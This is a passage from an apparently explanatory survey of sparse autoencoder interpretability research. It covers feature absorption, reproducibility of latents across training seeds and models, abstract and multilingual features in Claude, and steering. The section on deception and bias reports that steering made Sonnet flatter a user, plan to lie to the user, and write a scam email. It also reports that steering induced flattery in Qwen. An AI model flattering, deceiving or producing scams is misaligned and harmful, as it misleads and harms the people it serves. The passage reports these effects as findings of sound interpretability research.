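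Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent comes later. If the general latent does not fire on "short", the smallest reconstruction lacks the S direction, and a later latent cannot supply it. In the earlier calculation with an L1 penalty, absorption by an amount $\delta$ reduces the penalty by $\lambda\delta$ but adds $\delta^2$ to the smallest reconstruction's error. The best value is therefore $\delta=\lambda/2$, or 0.1 when $\lambda=0.2$, whereas the ordinary loss leads to full absorption.

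Bussmann and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE at layer 12, with an average of 40 active latents per token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE reduced absorption by about 90% but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. With five nested dictionaries, it took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, its reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions about as well as those from BatchTopK. The two methods' latents had similar automated interpretability scores.

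A four-layer model trained on children's stories provides an example that does not depend on spelling. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fires on words such as "she" and "girl" and on female names. In a dictionary with 1,000, the closest counterpart no longer fires on "Lily", because that name has its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also has a "Lily" latent, but its general latent for female words and names still fires on "Lily".

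The method also reduced the harm from making dictionaries larger. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed stable on almost all of Bussmann and colleagues' measures, while other SAEs often got worse. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the Matryoshka loss does not guarantee the same useful latents at different levels of sparsity.

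### Tests on data with known features

Researchers can check Gemma for a few known properties, such as a word's first letter, but they have no full list of the model's features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead uses artificial activations generated from a known list of features. Its data are much larger than earlier toy models' data and include superposition, correlations and hierarchies.

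SAEs with lower reconstruction error did not necessarily learn better latents on these data. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which use a more powerful encoder, reduced the error by exploiting interference between features without learning the features themselves.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the benchmark to compare four methods. Its recovery score is the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents, so 1 would be perfect:

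| Method | Variance explained, $k=20$ | Recovery, $k=20$ | Variance explained, $k=100$ | Recovery, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 | 89% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 | 89% | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 | 84% | 0.38 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest recovery at both settings, which makes it doubtful that they generally learn truer latents. This does not contradict the lower absorption in Gemma, because absorption concerns whether a general latent fires everywhere it should, while the recovery score averages over all kinds of features, including many specific ones.

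The ranking may also depend heavily on training settings. At $k=20$, BatchTopK scored only half as high as TopK, even though the two differ mainly in how they distribute active latents among tokens.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains dictionaries with 4,096 latents on the same benchmark, which has 16,384 features. It assumes that the dictionaries learn roughly the first 4,096 features and leave out the rest. The conjecture of Bricken and colleagues suggests instead that the latents would cover groups of related features more coarsely.

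### How much of the conjecture survives

The San Francisco and base64 families fit the idea that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary, but the "make sure" and earthquake latents do not. Defenders of the conjecture can reply that any summary omits something, and that the omissions follow a pattern, since Sonnet's dictionaries mostly lacked rare concepts. A small dictionary may still be a useful guide to common features, but a missing latent is not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

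The prediction that an unlimited dictionary would recover the true features has held up less well, at least for ordinary SAEs. A larger dictionary has room for more latents that represent combinations, such as "blue square", and in Gemma Scope absorption increased with dictionary size. Splitting could therefore continue even after every true feature had a latent, because latents for narrower combinations would still lower L0.

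The best defence of the idea that language models have a true set of features is that the training loss causes SAEs to miss it. Bussmann and colleagues built a toy model with a hierarchy of known features and gave the SAEs exactly as many latents as features. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. SAEs can therefore miss a true set of features when one exists, so their failures on language models do not prove that those models lack one.

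But this defence also makes the conjecture harder to test, because if its supporters can attribute every mismatch to the loss, no dictionary can count as evidence against it. Independent evidence has to come from how the model uses its activations. The experiment on "short" provides some, because removing the S direction from one latent removed that latent's effect on the answer. So the model was using the general feature even though the dictionary's general latent did not fire. A similar experiment could test whether GPT-2 uses the "Einstein" direction as a whole or only the parts it shares with other concepts.

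## Whether the same features recur across training runs and models

Researchers can also check whether latents match real features by retraining the dictionary with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. A latent should reappear if it matches something the model represents, but not if it depended only on the starting weights. Bricken and colleagues also expected features to recur across models, because a feature that helps one model represent text should help others too. If features do recur, findings about one model are more likely to apply to others.

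### The one-layer comparison

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on the same data with the same settings but different seeds, then trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on each. For each latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second whose activity correlated with it most strongly over about 41 million tokens. They compared activity rather than decoder directions because the two models' neurons do not correspond. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. This comparison somewhat favours the latents, because each neuron had only 512 possible matches.

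The Arabic-script latent had a counterpart whose activations correlated with its own at 0.91. But the two latents' logit weights, which give their direct effect on each next token, had a correlation of 0.23. Both latents strongly promote Arabic tokens. The logit-weight correlation is low because most of the vocabulary is other tokens, and the latents' small weights for those tokens are nearly unrelated. Bricken and colleagues attribute these small weights to interference from other features.

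A more extreme case is a pair of latents that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS One* in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The only token both strongly promote is the full stop that follows "pone".

To measure practical effects, the researchers multiplied each latent's activity by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. Similarity on this measure closely tracked similarity in activity. Latents that fire together in the two models therefore mostly help predict the same tokens, and the low correlation for Arabic does not mean that the latents have different functions.

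This experiment changed the transformer's seed, the SAE's seed and the SAE's training tokens at once. If a latent had no close counterpart, the two transformers might have learned different features, or the two SAEs might have split the same features differently. To distinguish these explanations, researchers first need to know how much dictionaries trained on the same model vary.

### New dictionaries for the same model

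Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the SAE's seed. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the latents:

1. Pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity between decoder directions. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently.
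2. Do the same with the encoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had about 131,000 latents. The threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is not especially strict, since it allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

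Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at distinguishing texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. The latent's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A single dictionary therefore misses some latents that a second run would find, even for the same model and data.

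The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as $k$, the number of active latents, increased, but it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, and that a dictionary is better viewed as a useful decomposition than as a list of the features a model truly uses.

Their warning also affects comparisons that use Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Another group had found good matches between latents at neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and part of that agreement may come from the shared seed.

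### Whether the method can be made consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that much higher consistency is possible and that researchers should report it routinely. Their score is the average cosine similarity of matched decoder directions. For dictionaries with $n$ latents, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\left|\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j)\right|$$

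where $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$ are decoder directions from the two dictionaries and $M$ is a one-to-one matching. Tuned TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached 0.80 on Pythia 160M.

An average similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the latents recurred. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and the residual stream, ignored encoder directions, and selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Their result shows that tuning can produce fairly consistent dictionaries, but it doesn't contradict the 42%.

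In theory, only one dictionary can explain all the activations, apart from the order and scale of its latents, if the activations are exact sums of at most $k$ features and certain other conditions hold. On artificial data that met these assumptions, TopK SAEs with as many latents as true features recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97. With twice as many latents as features, the recovery score was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77, because several latents could match the same feature about equally well and different runs kept different ones. With a tenth as many latents as features, agreement between runs fell to 0.60.

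In Pythia, latents that fired more often were more consistent. The average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. A related pattern appeared in the coverage tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, where rare concepts were the most likely to have no latent.

### Latents that come and go

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 to estimate how likely each latent is to reappear. For each latent in one reference SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. This share averaged about 75%. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

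The shares depended on how the SAE enforces sparsity:

| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.7% |

The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible latents and the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 than with TopK on GPT-2, but Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia. Song and colleagues' L1 dictionary had more latents that almost never fired, which lowered its average. The newer methods may therefore have made dictionaries less reproducible while improving reconstruction, but the evidence is mixed.

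Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less harm to the reconstruction and to next-token predictions. The descriptions of unstable latents more often concerned word fragments, while stable latents more often responded to phrases. The unstable share fell with more training, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

However, an unstable latent can still capture real structure. Suppose two SAEs cover the same plane, each with three latents 120 degrees apart, but one set is rotated 60 degrees from the other. Each latent's closest counterpart then has a cosine similarity of only $\cos 60°=0.5$, so none of them match.

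Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents in GPT-2 varied from run to run but together occupied much the same lower-dimensional region. They then built artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that confining features to a lower-dimensional region can make their latents unstable, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in a language model.

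### More reproducible dictionaries

Researchers can also use the differences between runs to build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. This method requires training several SAEs first.

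*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim and Dasari, 2026) uses six statistics from a single TopK run to predict which latents will recur. The best predictor is how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is, with latents in dense regions more likely to recur. Depending on the matching rule, part of this effect could be automatic, because a dense region contains more candidates for a match.

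*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes the encoder instead. An ordinary SAE computes every latent's activity in one pass, while this method searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six SAE methods. But agreement between runs would not settle Bricken and colleagues' worry that stronger algorithms could find structure the model itself cannot use, because every run could find that same structure.

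### Comparisons between different models

The one-layer study remains the main test of whether features recur when the same architecture is trained from a new random seed. Repeating it on a commercial model would require training the whole model twice. More research has compared models that differ in size or design, which requires a way to relate latents from different spaces.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) pairs latents from two models by how strongly their activations correlate, as in the one-layer study. It then tests whether the paired latents are arranged similarly in each model. One measure, SVCCA, finds the combinations of dimensions in the two spaces that correlate most strongly and averages those correlations. Another, RSA, checks whether latents that are far apart in one model are also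 far apart in the other. Rotating either space as a whole changes neither score.

| Models compared | Latents per dictionary | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (layer 3) and 160M (layer 5), emotion latents only | 32,768 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B (layer 11) and 9B (layer 21) | 16,384 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B (layer 25) | 65,536 and 32,768 | 0.30 |

Random pairings scored 0.15 for the Pythia emotion latents and 0.009 for the two Gemma models, so the similarity is well above chance. But the RSA score for the same Gemma layers was only 0.195, which suggests that the pairwise distances between latents agree much less.

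These scores also cover only a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top-activating word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% for Llama. They matched latents on 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, too few for rare latents to fire often. The two models in each pair also used the same tokenizer.

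Other methods train one dictionary for several models. In a universal SAE, the encoder for one randomly chosen model computes the latent activations at each training step, and a separate decoder for each model reconstructs that model's activations from them. This training pushes the latents to be common to all the models, so finding shared latents is not independent evidence that the models share features. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore compared such a dictionary with ordinary SAEs trained separately on three vision models. The share of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.5 was 38% for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that these methods align only the numbering of latents, while each model still has its own version of every concept.

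Crosscoders between models have a similar bias towards shared latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reduced this bias by reserving some of the 131,072 latents for each model. The paper compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3 8B.

To test the latents shared by Llama and Qwen, researchers took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user and found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged those latents' Qwen directions and added the result to Qwen's activations. This made Qwen flatter the user too, so at least some shared latents have similar effects in both models.

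Finding a latent in only one of two models doesn't show that the other lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but Llama may represent those positions differently. The Qwen latent appeared with all three of their crosscoder seeds. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared with only two of the three, as did narrower latents for Chinese political positions in Qwen.

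The largest model in these comparisons has about 20 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot train a second dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, so they cannot measure how many of the published latents would recur. Results from small models do not clearly predict this. Overlap falls as dictionaries grow, which suggests that dictionaries with millions of latents would overlap less, but Sonnet's dictionaries used the L1 penalty, which gave more stable latents in two of the three studies.

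### What recurrence can establish

Recurrence is good evidence that a latent does not depend on one set of starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those latents were stable, although automated descriptions of them could still score well. Stability therefore provides information that a plausible description does not.

A feature's recurrence across training runs cannot rule out errors common to all the runs. Feature absorption, for example, could cause a general latent to miss the same cases in each dictionary. Finding the feature in a second language model would not remove this problem if both dictionaries were trained with the same objective.

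Findings about frequent concepts are the safest to generalise. Another language model will probably have latents for emotions or dates, especially near its middle layers, but their number and the boundaries between them may differ. A single dictionary is weak evidence that a rare concept is present or absent. A researcher who trained the crosscoder with only one particular seed of the three would have missed Llama's latent for American exceptionalism.

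## Abstract, multilingual and multimodal features

American exceptionalism is a much more abstract concept than most that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model. Many of that model's latents respond to a kind of text, such as DNA sequences or base64. Others respond to one token in a particular context, and more than a hundred respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts.

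Templeton and colleagues wrote that the one-layer latents reflected "a very shallow knowledge of the world". They expected Claude 3 Sonnet to have features that show more understanding, and tested a few latents in detail. Some tests used computer code, where correctness can be defined precisely.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in other languages and in images

One latent in the 34M dictionary fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations are on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on mentions of similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus graded how well about 1,000 of the latent's activations fitted its description as a Golden Gate Bridge latent, and the strong ones all fitted well.

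This suggests that the text is about the bridge when the latent fires strongly, but not that the latent fires whenever the text is about the bridge. As a basic check, the researchers tested the latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. On every sentence, it had a higher average activity than any other latent. The Korean and Greek sentences share hardly any characters with the bridge's English name, so the latent can't simply be matching the English spelling.

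Several latents together represent the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent for the bridge itself is the most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next four most active respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

The Golden Gate Bridge latent also fires on pictures of the bridge. Sonnet accepts images, but Anthropic trained the dictionaries only on activations from text. Some latents fire strongly on many images regardless of content, so the researchers removed those that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining latents, this one was the most active on a picture of the bridge. The next two respond to places and phone numbers in San Francisco.

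The SAE learned its directions only from text, so it could not have learned to link them to images. If a latent fires on a picture, Sonnet's activation for the picture must be similar to its activation for the corresponding text. The result is therefore mainly evidence about Sonnet. The researchers chose the test images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and don't report how often a latent fails to fire on a matching image.

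A more abstract example is a latent for software backdoors that also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These pictures have little in common with code except the idea of secret access.

### Errors in code

The researchers gave Sonnet a short Python function that should add `left` and `right` but misspells the second name as `rihgt`. A latent in the 1M dictionary fired almost continuously once the misspelled name appeared. They then tested several narrower explanations:

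- The latent might be specific to Python, but it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, two other programming languages.
- It might respond to any typo, but it did not fire on an English sentence with directions to "turn rihgt".
- It might respond only to typos in code, but it also fired on division by zero and on a call asking a function to repeat something −1 times.

The latent also activates on array overflows and code asserting that 1 equals 2. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. They did not establish that it covers every kind, and they suspect that many other latents represent different errors.

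They also set the latent's activity to artificial values, a technique called steering. With the latent at three times its highest normal activity, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. At −5 times that highest value, Sonnet gave the result that the function would have returned without the misspelling. When the prompt also ended with the symbol for a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function with the right spelling.

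The first two steering results would also fit a latent that represents an upcoming error message rather than a mistake in the code. Raising such a latent would produce a message, and lowering it would prevent one. The rewritten function is harder to explain this way, because Sonnet corrected the mistake in the code. But Templeton and colleagues call this result "somewhat delicate", since it depends on the details of the prompt.

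### Functions that add

Another latent in the 1M dictionary fires on the names of functions that perform addition. The name itself is arbitrary, so Sonnet has to work out from the rest of the code what the function does:

| What the function `bar` does | Does the latent fire on `bar`? |
|---|---|
| Adds two numbers | Yes |
| Multiplies two numbers | No |
| Calls `foo`, which adds | Yes |
| Calls `goo`, which multiplies, although the code also defines `foo` | No |

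The last case shows that an addition elsewhere in the code is not enough to activate the latent. To get these cases right, Sonnet has to connect `bar` to the function it calls, and that function to its operation. The one-layer model can move information between tokens only once, in its single attention layer, so it probably could not represent these connections reliably.

The latent also affects Sonnet's answers. When Sonnet had to run code with an addition function, the latent was among the ten with the strongest attributions. The researchers then asked Sonnet for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet normally answered 2, but when they set the latent to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

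Other latents depend on structure or inference instead of particular words. Some fire on a certain position in a list, whatever the items are. They do not fire in the first line, probably because Sonnet does not yet have enough context to identify the text as a series of lists.

In another test, Sonnet had to complete a text in which John says he wants to be alone and which ends with "John feels". A latent for sadness fired on those last two words, although the text doesn't mention sadness. This latent and one for wanting to be alone had the largest effects on whether Sonnet gave "sad" a higher probability than "happy".

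### Steering as evidence

Texts that activate a latent show what it responds to, but a latent could respond reliably to a concept without affecting the output. Steering tests the effect directly. Templeton and colleagues split the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, set latent $i$ to a chosen value $c$ in the reconstruction, and added the error back. If the latent's original activity was $f_i$ and its decoder direction is $\mathbf{d}_i$, with length 1, the new activation is

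$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(c-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

They made this change at every token and ran the later layers as usual. They expressed $c$ as a multiple of the latent's highest activity in the SAE's training data. If that maximum is 4 and the latent is inactive, steering at ten times the maximum adds $40\,\mathbf{d}_i$ to the activation at every token.

The researchers interpreted the latents only from what activates them, then steered with them on prompts where they were inactive. The Golden Gate latent, set to ten times its maximum activation, made Sonnet identify itself as the bridge. A latent for transport infrastructure, set to five times its maximum, made Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. A wrong interpretation would be unlikely to predict such specific effects.

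The researchers selected latents with clear interpretations and did not report a success rate for a random sample. They also did not rigorously compare steering with latents to other steering methods.

Another limitation is that interesting effects usually required setting a latent outside its normal range. The researchers mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times its maximum. At around 100 times, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that strong values are necessary because a latent normally fires together with related ones, while steering changes only one.

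Steering shows what a direction can do at unusual strength, which may differ from what the latent does in normal use. Attribution and ablation are better evidence of normal use because they start from the latent's actual activity. The addition latent is a relatively strong case because attribution and steering both support its interpretation.

Steering also cannot easily separate the effects of closely related concepts. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 40 units along one also adds 12 units along the other. Some of the Golden Gate latent's effect could therefore come from nearby directions for other San Francisco landmarks.

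### Deception, bias and self-description

Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, power-seeking, bias, flattery and biological weapons, and steering with some of them changed Sonnet's behaviour. Sonnet lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" when a latent for flattering praise was set to five times its maximum activation. It planned to lie to the user when a latent for secrecy was set to the same multiple. It wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do, when a latent for scam emails was set to ten times its maximum.

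The researchers warn against reading too much into these latents and distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A model needs some representation of deception to follow a novel in which one character betrays another, so a deception latent is not evidence that the model tends to deceive. The latent's effect under steering is not evidence of this either, because an artificially strong activation can force behaviour that the model was trained to avoid.

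We should expect training on varied text to produce these latents, since such text includes many stories about betrayal and killer robots. Templeton and colleagues think that when the latents fire is more informative than their existence, for example whether one is active when Sonnet gives dangerous advice. They describe the latents as plausibly useful for safety but do not claim to have shown that they are.

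The same caution applies to questions about the model itself. The researchers asked Sonnet questions such as "How do you feel?" and excluded latents that also fired on a similar question about the weather. The most active remaining latents included ones for ghosts and souls, being trapped, giving an insincere "I'm fine", and AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity.

These latents do not imply that Sonnet is conscious or has malicious goals. Sonnet might use a latent for emotions when telling a user that it has none, or one for harmful AI when explaining that it was trained to be harmless. The researchers do not know how Sonnet uses these latents, but they suggest that its representation of itself as an assistant draws on common ideas about AI.

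One latent seems to contribute to this representation more directly. It activates on dialogue, on mentions of assistants, and on many prompts in Sonnet's chat format, although the SAE's training data contained no such chats. When the latent was set to −2 times its maximum activation, Sonnet answered "Who are you?" by saying that it was a person there to help.

### Shared concepts across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku

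The Golden Gate latent fires on translations of the same sentence, but this does not show how a model uses a shared concept to answer in each language. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and used attribution graphs to examine how it produced its answers.

The three graphs were very similar. Latents for smallness and for opposites led to latents for largeness, while other latents tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word. Of the 27 latents in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. The prompts therefore shared much but not all of the computation.

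To test the graphs, the researchers replaced groups of latents in the original model:

| Part of the task | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | From "opposite" to "synonym" | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Word | From "small" to "hot" | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | From the prompt's language to another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

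The replacement latents for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than activation on translated text alone. But the synonym latents changed the answer only once they reached about four times their natural activity, and the researchers used six times, so the intervention was again unusually strong. The graphs also omit an important step, in which the "opposite" latents seem to act by changing where the model attends.

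Lindsey and colleagues then measured how much languages overlap more generally. They took paragraphs on many topics, with translations into French and Chinese, and recorded which latents fired anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active latents for two versions, their overlap is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For example, if 60 latents fire on both versions and 100 fire on at least one, the overlap is 0.6. The researchers compared this overlap with that of unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Latents in the middle layers were much more likely to be shared, while those near the beginning and end were mostly specific to one language. This supports Templeton and colleagues' expectation that the middle of Sonnet would contain abstract features.

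The overlap was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its latents between languages as the smaller model does. But each model has its own dictionary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

English still has a special role in Haiku. The shared latents for largeness often have stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

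*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested the role of training data by training models on different mixtures of languages. The models formed representations shared across languages even when no language was dominant. Dominance in the training data could still affect which language becomes the default, and it might be why English did.

### Addition in citations and tables

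Haiku reuses latents across very different kinds of text. The latent that combines the final digits 6 and 9 in $36+59$ also fires on astronomical tables, tables of costs and academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku has to predict the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is $1959+36=1995$.

The citation does not mention addition or the year 1959. When the researchers replaced the latent with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead of 1995. The final digit changed as expected, since $9+9=18$. Like Sonnet's addition latent, the original latent represents an operation that the text may not mention, but it is narrower in that it applies only to certain final digits.

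### Abstract concepts found without a dictionary

In all these studies of Sonnet and Haiku, the researchers relied on a trained dictionary, so some of the abstract concepts might be products of dictionary training. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported similar concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using another method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the method calculates

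$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is its value at the last layer, at the same or a later token. The derivative measures how a small change in $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ affects $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$, and the researchers average it over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final steps gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

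In the intermediate layers, these lists contained concepts that were neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. They showed that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a face in an image, noticed a bug in code and identified a protein's function from its raw sequence. The lens has no sparsity penalty and is not trained to reconstruct activations, so it is unlikely to produce the same errors as an SAE. Its results make it more plausible that concepts such as "error in code" are part of how these models work.

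The two methods do not fully overlap, however. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, so it could miss a concept such as "a function that performs addition". It also selects for concepts that the model could put into words. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active as one of these representations, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked these representations, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but its more complex reasoning suffered. Much of what a dictionary has to describe may therefore be harder to name than a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge.

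### A richer model or a better dictionary

Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that had already found multilingual neurons and features. The new finding in 2024 was that a dictionary trained without labels could reveal many such features in a commercial model, and that it also worked on images although it was trained only on text. The small studies had given reason to expect interpretable latents in larger models, but the one-layer results gave little sign of how abstract these would be.

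Most of this change probably came from the difference between the models. The 2023 and 2024 dictionaries used the same basic type of SAE, and the code-error and addition latents appeared even in the smallest Sonnet dictionary, which has only eight times as many latents as the largest one-layer dictionary. Better dictionary training could not have revealed a feature shared by text and images in the one-layer model, because that model processes only text.

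The dictionary's size and layer still affect which of the model's features a researcher can find. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain latents for individual landmarks, because each landmark appears in text less often than code errors do. Haiku's latents are most independent of language in the middle layers, so a dictionary trained on Sonnet's first or last layers might have contained fewer abstract latents.

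Nobody has measured what share of Sonnet's latents is abstract. Templeton and colleagues found many of their examples through targeted prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Sonnet's latents for basic code syntax suggest that abstraction is uneven. Templeton and colleagues chose these latents for firing on Python and found that some also fire on Java, a related language, but not on more distant languages such as Haskell. They suspected that more abstract latents would cover more programming languages, but the code-error latent was the only clear example they found.

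## Automated scoring of latents

Templeton and colleagues tested the code-error latent by hand, writing prompts to rule out narrower explanations. Nobody can do this for millions of latents, so researchers have one language model describe each latent and use a model to score how well the description fits. This approach is called automated interpretability. Most claims about how interpretable a large dictionary is depend on these scores.

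### Character rules in the one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues could check some of their latents with simple rules. Arabic letters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and DNA sequences consist of the letters A, T, C and G. For a string $s$, the researchers estimated

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{context})}{P(s)}$$

which is high if the string is much more likely in, say, Arabic text than in the data as a whole. They used the rules to test two properties. A latent is specific if the context is usually present when the latent fires, and sensitive if the latent usually fires when the context is present.

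The Arabic latent is fairly specific, since 81% of the tokens on which it fires are in Arabic script. This share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activity exceeds 5. The latent is less sensitive, partly because other latents also respond to Arabic. In five examples it missed the prefix "al-", and another Arabic latent fired there instead. The correlation between the latent's activity and the rule, which depends on both specificity and sensitivity, was 0.74. The correlation was 0.8 for the DNA latent and 0.38 for one of the base64 latents.

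The low figure for base64 is mostly due to a bad rule. Hexadecimal strings also satisfy it, but they have their own latent. The DNA rule missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation, on which the latent correctly fired. The researchers had picked these contexts because they were easy to define. No simple rule exists for text about fantasy games, which they gave as an example of a harder case, and Templeton and colleagues found that the technique does not extend to abstract latents.

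Human ratings work for any concept but are slow. Jermyn's ratings in the one-layer study covered only 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons. The latents had a median score of 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the neurons. At one minute per latent, reading through the 11.7 million live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would take about 195,000 hours.

### Explaining and simulating

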